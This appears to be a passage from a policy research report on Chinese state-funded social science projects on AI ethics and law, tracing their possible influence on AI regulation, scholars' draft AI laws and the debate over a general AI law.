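None of the six articles reports a test of an AI system. Zhang and colleagues come closest, with a short section on whether existing technology supports the values in their survey. They discuss the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-4 and efforts to make credit scoring fairer, but they did not run GPT-4 or a credit-scoring system.

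In a 2024 article summarised in Social Sciences Perspectives, Ma Wen and Chen Yunsong gave ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot real disputes about race and compared their answers. They expected a model trained on Chinese text to reflect the cultural outlook of today's Chinese public, but found no clear difference between the two chatbots' answers. They attributed this to older material in the Chinese training data and suggested giving more weight to text from particular periods. The study has no known link to the fund's major projects.

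## What is known of the projects' influence on policy and law

No Chinese law or regulation on AI has a known link to one of the fund's major projects. The projects may still have had influence, because they reach officials most directly through reports that are not made public. Outsiders can check the order of events, and in most cases the official policy came before the tender topic.

### Which came first

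The table lists the main steps in Chinese AI policy alongside the fund's topics and projects on related subjects. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024) discusses several of the steps up to early 2024, and *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (Zhong Yiming, 2026) covers the rules on generative AI and labelling.

| Date | Official step | Related topics and projects of the fund |
|---|---|---|
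| July 2017 | State Council's development plan for new-generation AI | 2018 topic on journalism ethics; 2020 project on ethical risks |
| June 2019 | Expert committee's principles for "responsible AI" | 2021 topic on the philosophy of responsible AI |
| September 2021 | Ethics norms for new-generation AI | 2020 project probably already running |
| March 2022 | Party and State Council opinions on science and technology ethics | 2020 and 2021 projects probably already running |
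| January 2023 | Rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media take effect | 2024 and 2025 topic on deepfakes |
| August 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI take effect | 2024 topics on generative AI |
| October 2023 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | 2024 and 2025 topic on international AI governance |
| September 2025 | Rules on labelling AI-made content take effect | 2024 topics on AI-made content and communication risks |

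The 2017 plan called for more research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI, so the early grants fit an existing policy instruction. The topic in the National Office's 2021 tender also repeated an official phrase, "responsible AI" (负责任的人工智能), which a national expert committee on AI governance had used in the title of its 2019 principles.

The order of events does not prove that policy produced the topics. Universities and institutes suggest the topics, and ChatGPT could have prompted both the regulators' 2023 measures and the suggestions for the 2024 list.

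Projects could have influenced these rules only if they started early enough. The 2020 and 2021 projects probably began before the interim measures, but the six known articles all came out in 2024 or later, so any influence on the measures must have come through other work. Projects from the 2024 round had even less opportunity to influence the labelling rules. The winners of that round became public around February 2025, about half a year before the rules took effect, and regulators must have written the rules earlier still.

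Copyright may be an exception, because the tender came before the law. A lawyer quoted by Zhong points out that China's copyright law has no specific provision on training AI models. The interim measures forbid developers to infringe intellectual property, but they are only departmental rules, so courts can cite them when deciding what care a developer should have taken but not as the direct basis for finding infringement. A team working on the 2025 copyright topic could therefore still influence a revision of the law or a judicial interpretation.

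### Internal reports and advisory roles

The National Office edits an internal digest, the *成果要报* ("digest of results"), which carries findings from funded projects to senior leaders. Universities also submit their own policy reports to higher authorities. It is unclear whether the digest has included a report from any of the traced AI projects.

A leader's written comment on a report (批示), which universities and scholars often cite as proof of influence, would be weak evidence even if one surfaced for an AI project. The university gains from publicising the comment, and the report would probably stay classified, so outsiders could not check whether policy had changed as a result.

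It is also unclear whether Du Yanyong, Cheng Sumei, Xiao Jinghua or Shi Qian, the known or probable chief experts, sit on any drafting group, ethics committee or standards body for AI. The best-documented contact between one of their projects and a regulator was at the launch of Shi's project in December 2025, where the reviewers included a deputy director of Shanghai's cyberspace administration, according to Tongji University's own announcement. Reviewers at a launch mainly advise the team, though the contact may help the team reach regulators later.

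There is better evidence that scholars in general advise on AI legislation. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) describes some drafters of one scholarly proposal as government advisers on the subject. MLex is a trade news service, and no link between these advisers and a major project is known.

In its 2026 legislative plan (*全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划*), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress promises closer contact with the China Law Society, leading think tanks and research institutes, and more use of their findings. The plan does not mention the National Social Science Fund.

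### The scholars' draft laws

Published proposals are easier to trace than internal reports, and two complete draft AI laws are the best test of influence. In mid-2023 the State Council announced that it was preparing to submit an AI law to the legislature. A team led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its Model Law that August and a second version in April 2024. A separate group released the "scholars' draft" on 16 March 2024.

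Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, wrote the scholars' draft. The seven authors were:

- Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law
- Yang Jianjun, Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- Zhao Jingwu, Beihang University
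- Han Xuzhi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zheng Zhifeng, Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

Cheng's employer is a research institute under the industry ministry, so the group had at least one member close to government.

It is not known whether any of the seven held a major project at the time. Grants from the 2024 and 2025 rounds came too late to pay for the draft. Six of the seven joined Zhou Hui, who presented the Model Law, and one other scholar in the May 2024 symposium by Yang Jianjun and colleagues. The symposium lists one supporting grant from the fund, 23XFX001, whose first X marks an annual project for the western regions. Only Yang, in Xi'an, and Zheng, in Chongqing, work in the west, so one of them probably holds it. The fund therefore supported the debate over an AI law, but the known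 money came from a smaller grant than those for major projects.

Both drafts promote the industry as well as regulate it, and both apply their heaviest duties only to a limited group of systems.

| | Model Law 2.0 | Scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Systems under the strictest rules | those on a "negative list" | "critical AI" |
| Main control | developers and providers need a licence in advance | developers and providers must assess and disclose risks and plan for emergencies |
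| Other systems | providers register once they have enough users | lighter general duties |
| Copyrighted training data | statutory licences and fair use | free use if the purpose differs and the owner suffers no unreasonable harm |
| Free open-source AI | reduced liability or none, under conditions | outside the law's scope |

In the scholars' draft, critical AI covers systems used in critical information infrastructure, systems with a major effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. The draft would let people demand an explanation of an AI decision that may seriously affect them, reject a fully automated decision and have a human take part in a new one. Companies that had complied with the rules could also avoid some administrative and criminal liability. Zhao told the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the group also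 wanted the state to encourage AI insurance.

Version 2.0 of the Model Law imposes lighter requirements than version 1.0. In DigiChina's translation, version 1.0 requires registration for all products and services outside the negative list. Version 2.0 exempts services with few users and pure research and development. Version 1.0 also includes a principle that humans must always be able to supervise and control AI. None of the AI titles on the fund's known tender lists mentions this subject.

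### What became of them

Neither draft has become law. China still had no national AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The legislature's 2026 plan schedules 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. It lists AI legislation only among the preparatory items, which the responsible bodies are to research and draft for review when circumstances allow. The plan refers to legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, whereas the State Council referred to an "AI law" in 2023.

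The general law nevertheless looks delayed rather than abandoned, as officials have kept promising progress. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said that the government would speed up research on AI legislation (Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026)). The State Council's agenda for the year went further and called for faster work on a comprehensive law (MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026)). In early November, the legislature's Standing Committee passed laws on subjects from cross-border corruption to Antarctica. On AI, it ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)).

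The closest match between a scholar's proposal and official plans is in the structure of the legislation. In the 2024 symposium, Zheng proposed a general AI law with deliberate gaps that further laws would fill, some on algorithms, computing power and data, others on particular uses such as driverless cars. Caixin reported that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, described a similar design to reporters in November 2026, with a basic comprehensive law alongside legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and key applications.

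Zheng may have influenced that plan, but the resemblance does not prove it, because many people divide AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and Zheng took the division partly from a 2020 report by an American research centre. No official is known to have credited Zheng's proposal, and Zheng is not known to lead a major project.

Four institutes in Zhejiang, including Zhejiang University's law school, launched another scholars' draft of an AI law, with 99 articles, on 24 September 2026, according to Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). In Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), scholars said the draft protected users while addressing companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work and too many advance procedures.

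A second version followed on 7 November with rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Yang Feng (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, describes problems such as who bears the loss when an agent orders the wrong meal, and whether giving it a task also gives it legal authority to act for the user. The Zhejiang group's funding is unknown, and none of the fund's 15 tender titles on AI ethics, governance and law mentions agents.

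### Whether China needs a general law

The dispute over a general law is mainly about timing and form. Wang Yi sorts the positions into three groups. The first, which includes Zhou Hui's case for a comprehensive law, aims to balance several values. The second would fit legislation to the stage of development. Within it, Zhang Linghan proposes a law of general provisions, Li Xueyao would improve existing statutes, and Zhou Hanhua would begin with small, quick and flexible rules of lower legal rank. The third favors dispersed legislation over a single law.

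The argument for waiting is that nobody can yet tell which problems need legislation and which will disappear as the technology develops, as even Wang concedes. A detailed statute could entrench the wrong rules.

Supporters of a general law reply that separate rules have drawbacks too. They can overlap or define the same term differently, and Zhou Hui argues that their low legal rank limits what they can regulate and how. Cheng adds that companies complain that it is hard to tell where the official assessment of a model ends and its ethics review begins. A general law could merge these procedures without trying to settle every question about AI. For this reason, Cheng and Zheng both expect or recommend a fairly broad text, so they are closer to the cautious camp than one might expect of supporters of a general law.

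The government has so far taken the gradual approach, issuing rules on one technology after another, and cities have begun to legislate too. Outlook magazine's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) describes these local efforts as scouting the way for future rules on AI safety. At the press conference that Huanqiu reported, a vice-minister of justice praised "small, quick and flexible" (小快灵) law-making in general. Wang uses the same phrase for Zhou Hanhua's position, but this does not show who took it from whom.

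### Expertise and independence

On a favourable reading, the grants train people whom regulators will need. A major project can keep a team on one subject for up to five years, which is useful when rules depend on technical detail and there is little legal precedent. Zhu's proposals on false personal information, for example, deal with fault and causation, which courts must decide whether or not a general law passes. Because the legislature has yet to consider such a law, projects from the 2024 and 2025 rounds, which may run until late in the decade, could still contribute to it.

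On a critical reading, the fund influences what researchers conclude by choosing what they study. It publishes the topics, ranks political direction first among its review criteria and controls the release of sensitive results. The 15 project titles cover companies, media, young users and foreign governments, but none mentions the Chinese state's own use of AI in policing or surveillance. A team could raise that subject under a broad heading such as "risk governance", but its work would be subject to the same review system.

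In the 2024 symposium, Yang Jianjun called for limits on the use of AI in law enforcement, and for the law to prevent social scoring and the monitoring of people's emotions at work and school. The symposium acknowledges a grant from the fund, so the fund does not entirely exclude work on the subject. But the grant was for an annual project, for which applicants write their own titles, and Yang's examples of restraint came from Europe and the United States rather than from disputes over Chinese practice.

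Scholars with the fund's support can also disagree with the government's plans. Mei, for example, called a general AI law premature after the State Council had put one on its agenda. Political limits also come from sources other than the fund. The Model Law, which the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences paid for, requires AI activities to uphold "socialist core values" and bans content that incites subversion.

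On this evidence, researchers have room to argue about how to regulate companies but much less room to question how the state uses AI. The two readings are therefore compatible. Officials may find the research easier to use because the fund has already screened its direction, and that screening also makes researchers less likely to reach conclusions officials would not welcome.

It is unclear whether any researcher has measured the fund's effect on AI policy. Counting leaders' comments would not be enough, since comments show attention rather than a change in policy. A stronger study would trace specific proposals from a project into official drafts and check whether the same ideas had already appeared in party documents or in research the fund did not support.
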